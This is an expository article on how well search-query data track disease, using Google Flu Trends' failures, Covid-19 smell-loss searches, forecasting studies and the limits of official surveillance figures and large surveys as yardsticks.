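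It is hard to tell whether news coverage drove flu searches, because newspapers also write more about flu when there is more of it. *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance*, a five-year study of one area, found correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between local news coverage and Google Flu Trends in three outbreaks. In two of those outbreaks, news coverage correlated about as closely with actual cases. Stronger evidence that news affected searches comes from a few weeks in the spring of 2009, when coverage and the Google estimates both jumped but flu cases and calls to a nurses' advice line did not. In the 2012 outbreak, however, the Google estimates rose a week before news coverage did, which is evidence against news as the cause.

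Copeland and colleagues also published figures for the worst weeks of 2012–13. The table compares ILINet with the model in use at the time and two alternatives the engineers fitted to data from 2003 to 2012. One was the same model retrained, and the other used elastic net regression, which gives each query its own weight.

| Week starting | ILINet | Model in use | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
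|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

The timing fits the news explanation. Between the weeks of 30 December and 13 January, Google's estimate rose by almost two percentage points while the rate of influenza-like illness (ILI) hardly changed, so something other than illness was adding searches. New York State declared a public health emergency over flu that January.

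The last two columns show that much of the error in the week of 13 January came from an outdated model and a crude way of combining queries. The model in use was 6.04 points too high. Retraining would have removed about two-fifths of this error, and elastic net nearly four-fifths, although the engineers describe their correction for news coverage as a separate improvement. News could still be the cause, since a model that weighted each query separately could have learned from earlier scares to rely less on queries that respond to headlines. Google had not retrained the model every year because the 2009 version had "performed quite well". Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), who included members of Google's Flu Trends team, later developed the elastic net approach further in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*.

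Lazer and colleagues called the evidence for the news explanation "tenuous". One of their objections is that the estimates were already far too high relative to the official rate in 2011–12, before the coverage that Google blamed. This objection is strong because news coverage in one winter cannot explain errors that lasted two years.

They also argue that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 probably received at least as much coverage, yet the second model performed relatively well in both periods. Google's chart of news coverage and errors can't be used to check this, because the news data seem to start only in 2010. The objection is weaker because the engineers used data from 2005–06 and the spring of 2009 to choose the second model's queries, which would have favoured queries that stayed steady during those particular scares. Only the autumn of 2009 was a real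 test. The model did well nationally then, despite heavy coverage, so the objection still has some force.

Dutch data from the same pandemic also suggest that search-based estimates can keep tracking flu during heavy news coverage. *Comparison of five influenza surveillance systems during the 2009 pandemic* counted 2,194 newspaper articles and 294 television broadcasts about the virus in less than nine months. Google's estimates for the Netherlands still correlated strongly with the rate at which people consulted their doctors about flu-like illness, though estimates can correlate strongly and be consistently too high.

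Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, adds that Google Flu Trends may have made its own errors worse. Journalists used its record estimates to report how severe the season was, and their reports prompted more searches. Suppose news coverage first makes the estimate two points too high, and each point of error leads to coverage that adds another half a point. The error grows to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or four points. Duclos quotes headlines based on Google's data, so at least part of this loop existed, but nobody has measured how many searches it caused.

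### Changes to the search engine

Lazer and colleagues think a more likely cause, at least in part, was Google's own changes to its search engine. They call this "blue team" dynamics, in which the company that runs a service changes it for ordinary business reasons and so changes the data the service produces. (A "red team" would be outsiders who manipulate the data on purpose.) A search engine that suggests further searches will record more of them, even if no more people are ill or worried.

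They point to two changes. In June 2011, Google began to show lists of related searches, as Provine (2011) announced on the company's blog in *Organizing lists of related searches*. In February 2012, it began to list possible conditions when someone searched for a symptom. Zeiger (2012), in *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, explained that people who look up a symptom often go on to search for a related condition, and that the list would make this easier. Someone who searched for a cough might now click on "influenza", adding a second flu-related search.

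In the equation, such a change raises the search rates of the ill and the well together. Suppose both rise by 30% in the invented town. The model then estimates 2.9% when 2% of people are ill, and 8.1% when 6% are ill. Its estimates are too high every week, by 45% in the quiet week and 35% in the busy one. Similarly, the real estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. News coverage would be more likely to produce errors that come and go.

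The long run of overestimates began about two months after the June 2011 change. But Provine's examples, which are lists of Greek philosophers, American authors and film casts, have nothing to do with health, so we can only infer that the change affected flu searches. Zeiger's notice is about health, although its example is abdominal pain rather than fever or cough. The February 2012 change came too late to explain the 65% error in the first week of January 2012, so it could only have added to an existing problem.

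Google changed its search engine so often that some change would have come shortly before the errors, whenever they started. Timing is therefore weak evidence that a change caused them. Google's *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011) reported roughly 500 improvements in a typical year, or about ten a week. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) listed 40 for February 2012 alone, including another expansion of related searches.

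For further evidence, Lazer's group used Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose popularity matches a given series of numbers. They found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu closely followed the errors of Google Flu Trends. The new features might plausibly encourage these searches, but worried newspaper readers might make them too. Also, a tool that looks for the best match among a huge number of queries can easily find one by chance, as Google's original method could.

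The weekly figures for January 2013 are also evidence that the search engine was not the whole explanation. A permanent feature should inflate the estimates by a fairly steady proportion, but Google's estimate rose from 1.3 to 2.3 times the official rate in two weeks. Most likely, something lasting, perhaps the new features, pushed the estimates up from 2011, and news coverage added a brief and much larger error in early 2013. The two could also reinforce each other, because every worried reader who clicked on a suggestion made at least two searches.

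### What the secret query list leaves open

*Bring back Google Flu Trends*, an essay defending search-based surveillance, concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to determine what affected the system's performance. Olson and colleagues make a similar point, and both attribute the difficulty to Google not disclosing the search queries it used. Copeland and colleagues, who could see the queries, wrote that several flu-related ones had stayed unusually high in 2012–13 because of news reports. They did not name those queries or explain where their data on news coverage came from. Lazer and colleagues point out that Google could have published the news data because it raised no privacy concerns.

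With the list and weekly counts for each query, outsiders could have compared the explanations directly. If headlines caused the increase, searches for the words in them should have risen first and fallen when the coverage did. If the search engine caused it, the increase should have been largest for the searches it suggested and started on the day of the change. Flu searches in Spanish, for example, should have stayed normal, because the June 2011 feature at first worked only in English on google.com.

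The wording of the queries would also have helped. *Supporting Information*, a supplement to the survey study by Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2020), describes how trained coders separated searches that suggested illness, such as "fever and cough 5 days", from those that suggested curiosity, such as "1918 flu". Two coders agreed on 89% of 1,422 queries. But the coders counted a search for "flu" alone as a sign of illness, and a healthy newspaper reader could easily type the same word.

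Google had a real reason for secrecy, because the *New York Times* article had shown that publishing a query could distort how often people searched for it. But the company could have released the list for a model it had already retired, since any distortion would no longer affect the estimates.

### Concept drift or a fault from the start?

Of the four explanations, only the seasonal one is purely a fault that was present from the start. Some queries rose because it was winter, not because people had flu, and the unusual timing of the 2009 pandemic exposed this. On a graph, the fault would look like concept drift, because the same number of searches suddenly went with more illness. The difference is that the engineers could in principle have found the fault in 2008 by checking whether each query also rose during outbreaks at other times of year. This would have been difficult in practice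 because the CDC published no figures outside the flu season.

The change in wording was concept drift. Searches for bronchitis and pneumonia had tracked the ILI rate well for years, and there was no sign in the earlier data that a new virus would break the link. Changes to the search engine would also be concept drift, and their effect would last until someone recalibrated the model. Google was in an unusual position because it was changing the relationship that it relied on.

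News coverage caused errors through both concept drift and the model's design. The drift was a temporary surge in searches by healthy people. Google's engineers had known since 2008 that this could happen, but they kept a model that gave the most popular queries the most influence, with a filter designed for spikes of a week or less.

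## Did search signals do better during Covid-19 and since?

Researchers tried search-based surveillance again during Covid-19, this time with a promising search term. Many winter infections cause a cough or fever, but few make people suddenly lose their sense of smell, so a rise in searches for "loss of smell" looked like a fairly clear sign of Covid-19. This held in some places for a while, and adding these searches to forecasts improved them modestly. But news coverage also increased the searches, and their link with reported cases weakened when a new variant of the virus arrived.

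Most studies of these searches used Google Trends, a public tool that shows a search's share of all Google searches, scaled so that the day or week with the highest share in the chosen period is 100. Researchers outside Google can therefore repeat the work, which they could not do with Google Flu Trends because Google kept its list of queries secret.

### Two routes to the same search

*Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) describes two ways an epidemic can produce searches for "loss of smell". In the symptom-led route, people catch the virus, lose their sense of smell, search for the symptom, take a test and later appear in the case count. In the attention-led route, rising case counts lead to news coverage, which makes more people aware of the symptom, and some of them search for it. The symptom-led route adds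 to the ill part of the earlier equation, which splits searchers into the ill and the well, while the attention-led route adds mainly to the well part.

Searches can come before or after a rise in cases, depending on whether illness or news prompts them. Suppose a woman loses her sense of smell on a Monday, searches for the symptom on Tuesday, takes a test on Thursday and enters the official count the following Monday, six days after her search. The count jumps that Monday, and newspapers report it on Tuesday with a list of symptoms. A healthy reader then looks up "loss of smell" on Wednesday, two days after the rise in cases.

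Search totals include both people who are ill and people who are curious. Searches should peak before reported cases if most searchers are ill, but at the same time or later if most are curious. Studies of different countries and months could therefore disagree about which peaks first and all be correct.

Even when searches rise before cases do, the searchers may not be ill, because news can also arrive before the virus. In 2020, India and South Africa had their first waves later than most of the other countries in a nine-country comparison, but their searches for "COVID" surged at about the same time as those in the other countries.

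### Before and after the news broke

On 16 March 2020, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the German virologist Hendrik Streeck named loss of smell and taste as symptoms of Covid-19. Media around the world repeated it. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) examined searches for smell loss in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches began to rise in the week of the interview or the week after, while in Italy and Switzerland they rose earlier. The 15 countries were at very different stages of their epidemics, so news coverage is the likely reason their searches rose at about the same time.

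The interview also makes it possible to look at searches from before most people had heard of the symptom. For eight countries, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues correlated daily searches for smell and taste loss with new cases, from each country's first case until 15 March:

| Country | Cases per million people by 15 March | Correlation of searches with new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 411 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 170 | 0.57 |
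| France | 81 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 58 | 0.00 |
| Portugal | 24 | −0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0.74 |
| United States | 11 | −0.08 |
| Brazil | 1 | −0.01 |

The searches generally tracked cases in countries where many people were ill, but not where few were. Germany and the United Kingdom don't fit this pattern, because Germany had almost three times as many cases per million as the United Kingdom, yet its searches didn't correlate with cases at all. The high correlations elsewhere are also weaker evidence than they look, because cases were rising steeply in those weeks and would have correlated with anything else that was rising.

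Comparing regions within one week avoids that problem. *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches* (Asseo, Fierro and colleagues, 2020) found that in the week of 11–17 March, Italian regions with more new cases per person also had more searches for smell loss, with a correlation of 0.97. National news reaches every region, so it cannot easily explain why Lombardy searched more than regions with little Covid-19. American states showed a similar pattern in the first week of April, with a correlation of 0.74. Searches for loss of sight and hearing, which served as a control, had little relation to cases in the United States.

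In Italy, searches for smell loss began to rise before the first news reports, which is good evidence that many of the early searchers there were ill. In the United States, searches and media coverage rose to their first peak together. From March to August 2020, the correlation between smell-loss searches and digital news coverage was 0.50 in the United States and 0.17 in Italy.

Searches for smell loss then stopped tracking cases in the United States. Cases surged again from the middle of June to a peak on 17 July, but the searches did not rise with them, so anyone relying on searches would have missed the second wave. By then the symptom was common knowledge, and people who lost their sense of smell may no longer have needed to look it up, though Asseo and colleagues did not test this.

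### Which search terms survive a stricter test?

Early in the pandemic, many researchers correlated the raw popularity of a symptom search with the number of cases. Sato, Mano and colleagues identified three faults in this approach in *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results* (2021). Two series that both rise for months will correlate even if they are unrelated. Researchers often tested dozens of search terms without allowing for luck. With 54 useless terms and the usual 5% threshold, about three would pass by chance. And few studies properly accounted for news coverage.

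They repeated the exercise with methods designed for time series, using 54 English terms in eight countries and 60 Japanese terms in Japan. They removed the long-term trend and the yearly seasonal pattern from each search series, then checked that what remained no longer drifted up or down. Next they fitted a model that, in its simplest form, looks like this:

cases this week = c + a × cases last week + b × searches last week + error

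If b is reliably different from zero, past searches help predict cases even when past cases are already known. Statisticians call this Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, although it does not establish a cause. Finally, the researchers adjusted the results for the number of terms tested.

In the median country, 33 terms passed the usual correlation test and only 10 passed the stricter one. "Loss of smell" passed in all nine countries, and no other term passed in more than five. But in Japan, the one country for which Sato and colleagues had news data, searches for smell loss no longer helped predict cases once the model included the number of articles mentioning the symptom.

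The Japanese result is possible even if the searchers were ill. As with flu, an outbreak can prompt both news articles and searches by people who are ill, so a model that has one gains little from the other. The team also ran the test in reverse and found that past cases rarely helped to predict searches. They did so for only one term in Britain, one in Japan, two in India and at most 11 in South Africa. This is evidence against a slow effect in which attention to rising cases led people to search, although weekly data would miss readers who reacted to the news within a day or two.

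### Do searches improve a forecast?

As with flu, search data are useful only if they improve on forecasts made from past official figures alone. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, which covered 306 American hospital regions between June and December 2020. Their basic model used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier to forecast cases 7 to 21 days ahead. They then added each of five other indicators separately, including searches for loss of smell or taste.

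McDonald and colleagues found that searches improved the forecasts and were the only one of the five indicators that helped on average while cases were rising, when a warning is most useful. The improvement vanished when they replaced the indicators with random noise, so it did not come merely from having a more complicated model. Still, they describe the gains from all five indicators as modest.

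Their test also favoured the searches in one way. The model used the other indicators only from when they would have been available, but it used the search data with no delay, even though Google published them at least a week late throughout 2020. The authors reasoned that Google could have released them faster. A forecaster who had to wait a week would probably have gained less. But Google also withheld the figures for about two-thirds of the regions on a typical day to protect privacy, and the model treated these gaps as zeros, which may have hidden some of the signal's value.

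Velichko and Mahmoud ran forecasts in both directions. For each of eight pairs of a search term and an official figure, one model predicted the figure from its own previous 14 days, and another also had 14 days of searches. They then swapped the two series and asked whether the official figure improved forecasts of the searches. The models looked 1 to 14 days ahead. Each learned from the first 60% of a 400-day window and faced a test on the rest, and the window then moved forward a day at a time. The table gives the average change in typical error, so a minus sign means a better forecast:

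| Search term | Official figure | Adding searches to forecasts of the figure | Adding the figure to forecasts of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loss of smell" (US) | Reported cases | −9.9% | +1.8% |
| "covid vaccine" (US) | Vaccinations | −2.5% | +15.8% |
| "loss of smell" (world) | Reported cases | −1.5% | +1.7% |
| "lockdown" (US) | Strictness of restrictions | −0.9% | +22.7% |
| "covid symptoms" (US) | Hospital patients | +1.8% | +10.3% |
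| "covid test" (US) | Share of tests that were positive | +7.0% | −1.9% |
| "covid symptoms" (world) | Reported cases | +9.8% | +20.2% |
| "flu" (US) | Reported Covid-19 cases | +15.0% | +24.5% |

Searches for "loss of smell" gave by far the largest gain. They cut the error in forecasts of American cases by about 1% one day ahead and 18% two weeks ahead, and they helped in 64% of the windows. Case counts did not improve forecasts of the searches. This fits the idea that symptoms prompted the searches, though such a test cannot identify a cause. Worldwide, the same searches helped in only 31% of windows. A global total combines countries whose waves came at different times and whose people mostly don't search in English.

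Half of the search terms in the table made the forecasts worse. Extra information can do this when a link the model learns from the first part of a window no longer holds in the second. "Covid test" is a likely example, since people searched for tests when they felt ill, but also when they planned to travel or couldn't find a test. The paper reports that these searches also changed the spread of the forecast errors, but that is of little use to a health department whose forecasts have become 7% less accurate. Searches for "flu", which the authors chose as a stress test, had a similar but weaker effect.

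Even the 9.9% gain is retrospective. The case data come from an August 2024 archive, which includes corrections that nobody had at the time. McDonald and colleagues found that using corrected data could make forecasts look up to 10% better than they would have been in real time. This bias partly cancels out when both models use the same corrected data, but the real-time gain could still have been smaller.

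### A new variant and a different meaning

*Autoimmunity, COVID-19 Omicron Variant, and Olfactory Dysfunction*, a literature review, describes the Omicron variant, first reported in November 2021, as far less associated with smell problems than earlier variants. If the share of infected people who lose their sense of smell fell from 60% to 20%, and those people searched as often as before, each search would represent three times as many infections. A model fitted to the earlier variants would then estimate only a third of the actual infections. Such a change in the relationship between searches and infections is called concept drift, and it may also have happened when a new flu virus arrived in 2009.

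Marty, Ramos-Maqueda and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of the COVID-19 pandemic through the lens of google searches*, used data from 221 countries and territories to follow the change. Of the terms they tried, "loss of smell" and "loss of taste" correlated most strongly with daily cases in 2020 and 2021, but even these correlations were weak in most countries, at about 0.2 or less in three-quarters of them. In 2022, the median correlation fell to nearly zero. In South Africa, for example, searches for "loss of smell" rose and fell with the first three waves, then barely moved in the waves after Omicron appeared.

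Searches for "COVID symptoms" remained more reliable, at least until the second half of 2022, presumably because they don't depend on which symptoms a variant causes. But news can more easily inflate general searches like this, which may have been what went wrong with Google's second flu model. *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* tried to reduce this problem by using models that minimised the effect of news, and concluded that searches could have given an early indication of Covid-19 at the national level.

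Searches also came to give less early warning. Marty and colleagues found that searches for smell loss in 2020 typically best matched the cases reported 11 days later. From 2021, the lead was about three to six days. They suggest that it fell because better testing let official counts catch up with the searches. If so, part of the original lead was due to slow testing.

Toomre, Kandula and Shaman (2023) found much more favourable results in *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search*. Searches for loss of smell or taste peaked two to three weeks before hospital admissions and deaths in Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.85 over 2020–22. The match held through the Omicron wave in the United States.

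These findings may both be right, because they concern different targets. Omicron caused less smell loss and less severe illness per infection. If both fell by about the same proportion, a given number of searches would go with far more cases than before but roughly the same number of hospital admissions. Toomre and colleagues suggest a possible biological reason for this, that smell loss may reflect how readily a variant infects the lungs. Their use of weekly data probably also raised the correlation by smoothing out much of the noise in daily figures.

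### Checking searches against symptoms

Case counts depend on who gets a test, and hospital admissions include only severe illness. To find out how well searches follow symptoms in the whole population, researchers need to ask a random sample of people about their recent symptoms. The Winter COVID-19 Infection Study did this in England from 13 November 2023 to 7 March 2024, collecting 386,343 questionnaires from 111,752 participants in randomly chosen households.

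Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, compared these answers with Google searches for five symptoms. They first reweighted the answers to match the census, because participants were older and wealthier than average. The survey measured how many people had a symptom on a given day, but people are more likely to search when a symptom is new. The researchers therefore estimated how many people developed each symptom per day by dividing the number who had it by its average duration. If 2% of people have a cough and coughs last ten days, about 0.2% develop one each day. They also moved the resulting curve to an earlier date, by an amount that depended on the duration, because people with a symptom today fell ill some time ago.

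Comparing the daily growth rates of the two series is a harder test than comparing their levels, and the agreement varied widely by symptom. For sore throat, the highest correlation was 0.81 (90% interval 0.69 to 0.90), while for shortness of breath it was only 0.25 (0.09 to 0.44). Searches for shortness of breath kept rising for most of the winter, but the symptom itself peaked in late December.

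Searches also came later than the symptoms:

| Symptom | Days by which searches lagged | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | −1 to 6 |
| Sore throat | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Cough | 5 | 0 to 8 |
| Loss of smell | 9 | 3 to 13 |
| Shortness of breath | 12 | 5 to 16 |

People may wait to see whether a symptom passes before they look it up, which could explain some delay, but nine days seems too long to wait before looking up a lost sense of smell. Asplin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how long symptoms last, which would have shifted the survey curve too early and made the searches look later than they were. They estimated that the average fever lasted at least nine days in every age group, compared with one to five days in other research. Participants could give only one starting date for all their symptoms, and some had recovered up to a week before they answered.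 An error of that size could account for most or all of the three-day lag for fever.

Searches can lag behind symptoms and still lead official figures, because a test result or hospital admission comes even later. But the lag means that searches give less warning of an outbreak than their lead over case counts suggests.

The match also varied by age. Searches for cough and fever had a second peak that winter, as did the symptoms themselves among children aged 3 to 17, where the peak was marked. The three oldest age groups had no second peak in any symptom. For fever, the correlation with searches was highest among children, at 0.84, presumably because their parents were searching. Google does not publish searchers' ages, so researchers cannot reweight searches to match the census as they can with a survey.

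### From search engines to chatbots

The habit of searching for symptoms has changed over time. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2025) estimates that American searches for "cough" rose from about 16 million in 2004 to 48 million in 2019, while doctor visits for a cough, adjusted for population growth, fell from about 35 million to 20 million. Based on these rough search totals, searches per visit rose more than fivefold. A formula fitted in 2004 and never updated would have overestimated 2019 visits by the same factor. The cause is uncertain. People may have found reassurance online, or they may have searched because they couldn't afford a doctor.

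AI chatbots could now have the opposite effect and make search-based estimates too low. In the invented town's severe week, there were 300 flu cases and 200 searchers. If 40% of those searchers had asked a chatbot instead, 120 would remain, and the old rule (subtract 50 and double the rest) would give an estimate of 140 cases, less than half the true number.

Google Trends would hide some of this change, because it reports each search as a share of all searches. If people took 40% of their questions on every topic to chatbots, the share about symptoms would stay the same. That share would fall if questions about symptoms moved faster than other searches. This seems plausible, since a chatbot can reply with follow-up questions, such as how long a fever has lasted, but is no quicker at finding a shop's website. If younger adults switch sooner, the remaining searches will also increasingly reflect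 the illnesses of older people.

Figures on how many people have switched from search engines to chatbots are sparse and out of date. Heumann and Steinhubl cite a 2024 survey in which 17% of adults used AI chatbots at least once a month to find health information. The share is probably higher now, but a survey like this cannot show how many searches have disappeared, because people may ask a chatbot and search as well.

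No published study appears to have measured how the move to chatbots has affected the volume of symptom searches or the accuracy of any nowcast. Researchers are only beginning to consider it as a source of error. In their November 2026 guide, *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto warn that Google Trends measures public interest, not disease. They list news coverage, celebrity endorsements and Google's share of the search market among the things that can distort it, but they do not list chatbots. Recently published studies may also use older data. The English comparison used searches from the winter of 2023–24, and none of the paired forecasts by Velichko and Mahmoud uses data from after August 2024.

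## How far can the official figure be trusted as the yardstick?

Researchers measure a nowcast's error against an official figure, which is usually a proxy too. When Google's flu estimate peaked at 10.6% in the winter of 2012–13, critics compared it with ILINet's peak of 6.1%, which was the share of clinic visits for flu-like illness, not the share of Americans who had flu. When a nowcast and the official figure diverge, either one may have stopped tracking the disease.

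### From infection to published rate

People who catch flu appear in the ILI rate only if they develop the symptoms that count as ILI and see an ILINet doctor whose clinic sends in its report. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues point out in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (2018) that many infections cause no symptoms and that clinics take part voluntarily. Other illnesses keep the rate well above zero outside the flu season, when flu causes very little of the ILI that doctors see.

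The rate also depends on patients who don't have ILI, because it is a share of all visits. Suppose a group of clinics sees 1,000 patients in a normal week, 40 of them with ILI, which gives a rate of 4%. In Christmas week another 40 come with ILI, but fewer routine appointments bring the total down to 800. The rate rises to 5%, although the number of ILI patients hasn't changed. The official peak of 2012–13 came in the week starting 23 December, so a drop in other visits may have inflated it. If so, Google's error that winter was even larger than the two peaks suggest.

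A count of laboratory-confirmed cases excludes other viruses, but it misses people at more steps. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, estimated how many people with the new flu passed each step, among those who did not need hospital treatment:

| Step | Share who passed it | What can change the share |
|---|---|---|
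| The ill person sees a doctor | 42–58% | Worry, news coverage |
| The doctor takes a swab | 19–34% | Doctors' habits |
| The swab goes to a public health laboratory | 20–30% until 12 May, then 5–15% | Official guidance, laboratory capacity |
| The test detects the virus | 90–100% | Quality and timing of the swab |
| The result reaches the CDC | 95–100% | Delays and mistakes |

Each reported case outside hospital stood for an estimated 33 ill people until 12 May and about 84 afterwards. The ratio rose because public health laboratories could no longer test everyone, so new guidance told doctors to focus testing on the most serious cases. Even if the number of ill people had stayed the same, the number of reported cases outside hospital would have dropped by about 60%.

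### More visits from the same illness

ILINet needs no laboratory, but it depends on people deciding to see a doctor. Cook and colleagues, who used ILINet to judge Google's models, mention evidence that people with fairly mild illness sought care more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic.

Telephone surveys also suggest that the share of ill people who seek care changes over time. Reed and colleagues cite one from 2007 in which 42% of people with flu-like illness said they had sought care, and another from May 2009 in which 52% had. In *Self-Reported Influenza-Like Illness and Receipt of Influenza Antiviral Drugs*, Biggerstaff, Jhung and colleagues (2012) found that 40% of ill adults had sought care from September 2009 to March 2010. With these changes, the official rate could have risen by almost a quarter and then fallen back without any change in the amount of illness. The surveys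 covered different states, so the true size of the swing is uncertain.

This makes ILINet a less reliable yardstick for the spring of 2009. But even if half of the official excess of 10.3 percentage points came from people being quicker to see a doctor, the 0.3 points estimated by Google's original model would still have been far too low.

In England, the relative size of the pandemic's summer and autumn waves depended on the measure used. *Internet-based surveillance of Influenza-like-illness in the UK* reports that the summer wave looked much higher than the autumn one in consultations with family doctors, but the two were about equal once officials adjusted for the share of patients who tested positive for the new virus.

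Officials also had to guess what share of ill people sought care, and they assumed it was half once a national flu service opened in July. Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues (2011), in *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour to estimate the magnitude*, sent volunteers a weekly online questionnaire and found that the share was 43.1% at the summer peak and 34.5% at the autumn peak. Dividing the autumn cases by 34.5% instead of 50% raises the autumn estimate by 45%, and the corrected epidemic peaked in October, not July. The timing of deaths supports the correction, since 80% came in the autumn wave. But the volunteers were not a random sample. Too few were older people, and some may have signed up because they were ill.

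### First figures and final figures

Late reports can change a week's ILI rate considerably. Suppose the clinics that report on time have seen 10,000 patients, 620 of them with ILI, for a rate of 6.2%. The late clinics then report 5,000 more patients, 130 of them with ILI. The rate falls to 750 out of 15,000, or 5.0%.

*A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* reports that the CDC's first figure for the third week of 2015 was 6.2% in the health region that includes New York and New Jersey. The CDC revised it to 5.6% the next week and eventually to 5.0%. A nowcast of 5.0% would have matched the final figure, but at first it would have looked 1.2 points too low.

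Researchers can measure such errors because a public archive holds the first-release figures from the 2009–10 season onwards. Kandula and Shaman's results, leaving out 2012–13, imply a typical first-release error of just under 0.2 percentage points for the whole country and about 0.8 points for the region that includes California. In that region, Google's estimates were nearly as accurate as the first official figures only because those figures were much less accurate than elsewhere.

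*Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* notes that revisions to the ILI rate can reach 25% in either direction and continue for 40 weeks. Laboratory and hospital figures are revised too. In *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013) found that the share of positive flu tests in the Mid-Atlantic states for one December week rose from 20% to 40% as more results came in. Most revisions to hospital admissions are small, but *Flusion* (2024) gives an extreme example from Washington state, where the number of flu admissions reported for 7 October 2023 fell from 43 to 4.

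### Covid-19 case counts

Unlike late reports, most home test results never reach the official case count. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the count came mostly from positive tests reported by laboratories. Once home tests became common, many people tested positive at home and didn't tell any health authority. Nobody knows exactly how many cases the counts missed, because an unreported test leaves no record.

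Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus and 400 of them test positive at a laboratory. If 250 of those 400 switch to home tests and don't report the results, the official count drops by more than 60%, to 150, even though the epidemic is as large as before. The change in testing guidance in May 2009 had a similar effect, except that officials knew the date of the change.

Home testing complicates the finding by Marty and colleagues that searches for smell loss almost stopped tracking cases in 2022. Omicron probably reduced the number of these searches per infection, but home testing also reduced the number of reported cases per infection. If searches per infection fell to a third of their old level and reported cases per infection fell to half, searches per reported case would fall only to two-thirds. Comparing searches with case counts would then underestimate how much the relationship between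 searches and infections had changed. Changes in case reporting could also explain part of the weaker correlation, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two series alone. The English random-sample survey avoided this problem by asking people directly about their symptoms.

### A record season that was also moderate

Official measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. In January 2026, doctor's visits for flu-like illness reached their highest level since at least the 1997–98 season, according to CDC figures reported in Goodman's *Flu-like illness reaches highest level in the US in 25 years*. But the cumulative hospitalisation rate was the third highest for that point in the season since 2010–11. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) says the agency preliminarily rated the season as moderate, with more than 40,000 hospital admissions in the worst week.

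There are several possible reasons. The main strain, subclade K, differed enough from earlier viruses to partly evade people's immunity, so it may have infected many people without making each of them sicker. Doctor's visits also include patients with other viruses, while the CDC's hospitalisation rate counts only laboratory-confirmed flu. And admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December, when the small number of routine appointments over Christmas may have inflated the share of visits due to ILI.

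A nowcast that showed a record season would have been right by one of these measures and too high by the other. The CDC has changed the measure it uses to judge forecasts. In 2015–16, teams in FluSight, its annual forecasting challenge, had to predict the ILI rate. The 2025–26 evaluation scored predictions of hospital admissions instead.

### Why a huge survey can be wrong

Researchers can bypass clinics and laboratories by surveying large numbers of people online. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., *Nature*, 2021) compared two such surveys with the CDC's count of American adults who had received a first Covid-19 vaccine dose. A survey of Facebook users run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each wave. By May 2021, the Facebook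 survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey's was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios, was much more accurate.

The survey's size did not help because the people who answered differed from those who didn't. Suppose half of all adults are vaccinated, and vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer. About 67% of the answers will then come from vaccinated people, so the survey's estimate will be 17 points too high. Increasing the number of answers from 300 to 250,000 would reduce random error but not this bias.

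Bradley and colleagues used a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that splits the error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population (about 0.5 when roughly half are vaccinated), and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated. With 250,000 answers from about 255 million adults, f is about 0.001 and the middle factor is about 32. A ρ of only about 0.01 is therefore enough to produce an error of 0.17, and a correlation that small is impossible to notice without an outside figure for comparison.

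A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to 0.17, with σ = 0.5, gives n = (0.5/0.17)², or about 9. By this measure, the survey's quarter of a million answers were about as accurate as answers from nine people chosen at random. The survey looked extremely precise because the usual formula for a random sample of 250,000 gives a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points.

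Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination. They reply that they built it to detect changes and compare places, which works as long as the bias stays about the same. They tested this by ranking the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, but most adults could not yet get a vaccine and the states had similar rates. By early May, the rank correlation had reached 0.8. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match the survey's rankings that summer.

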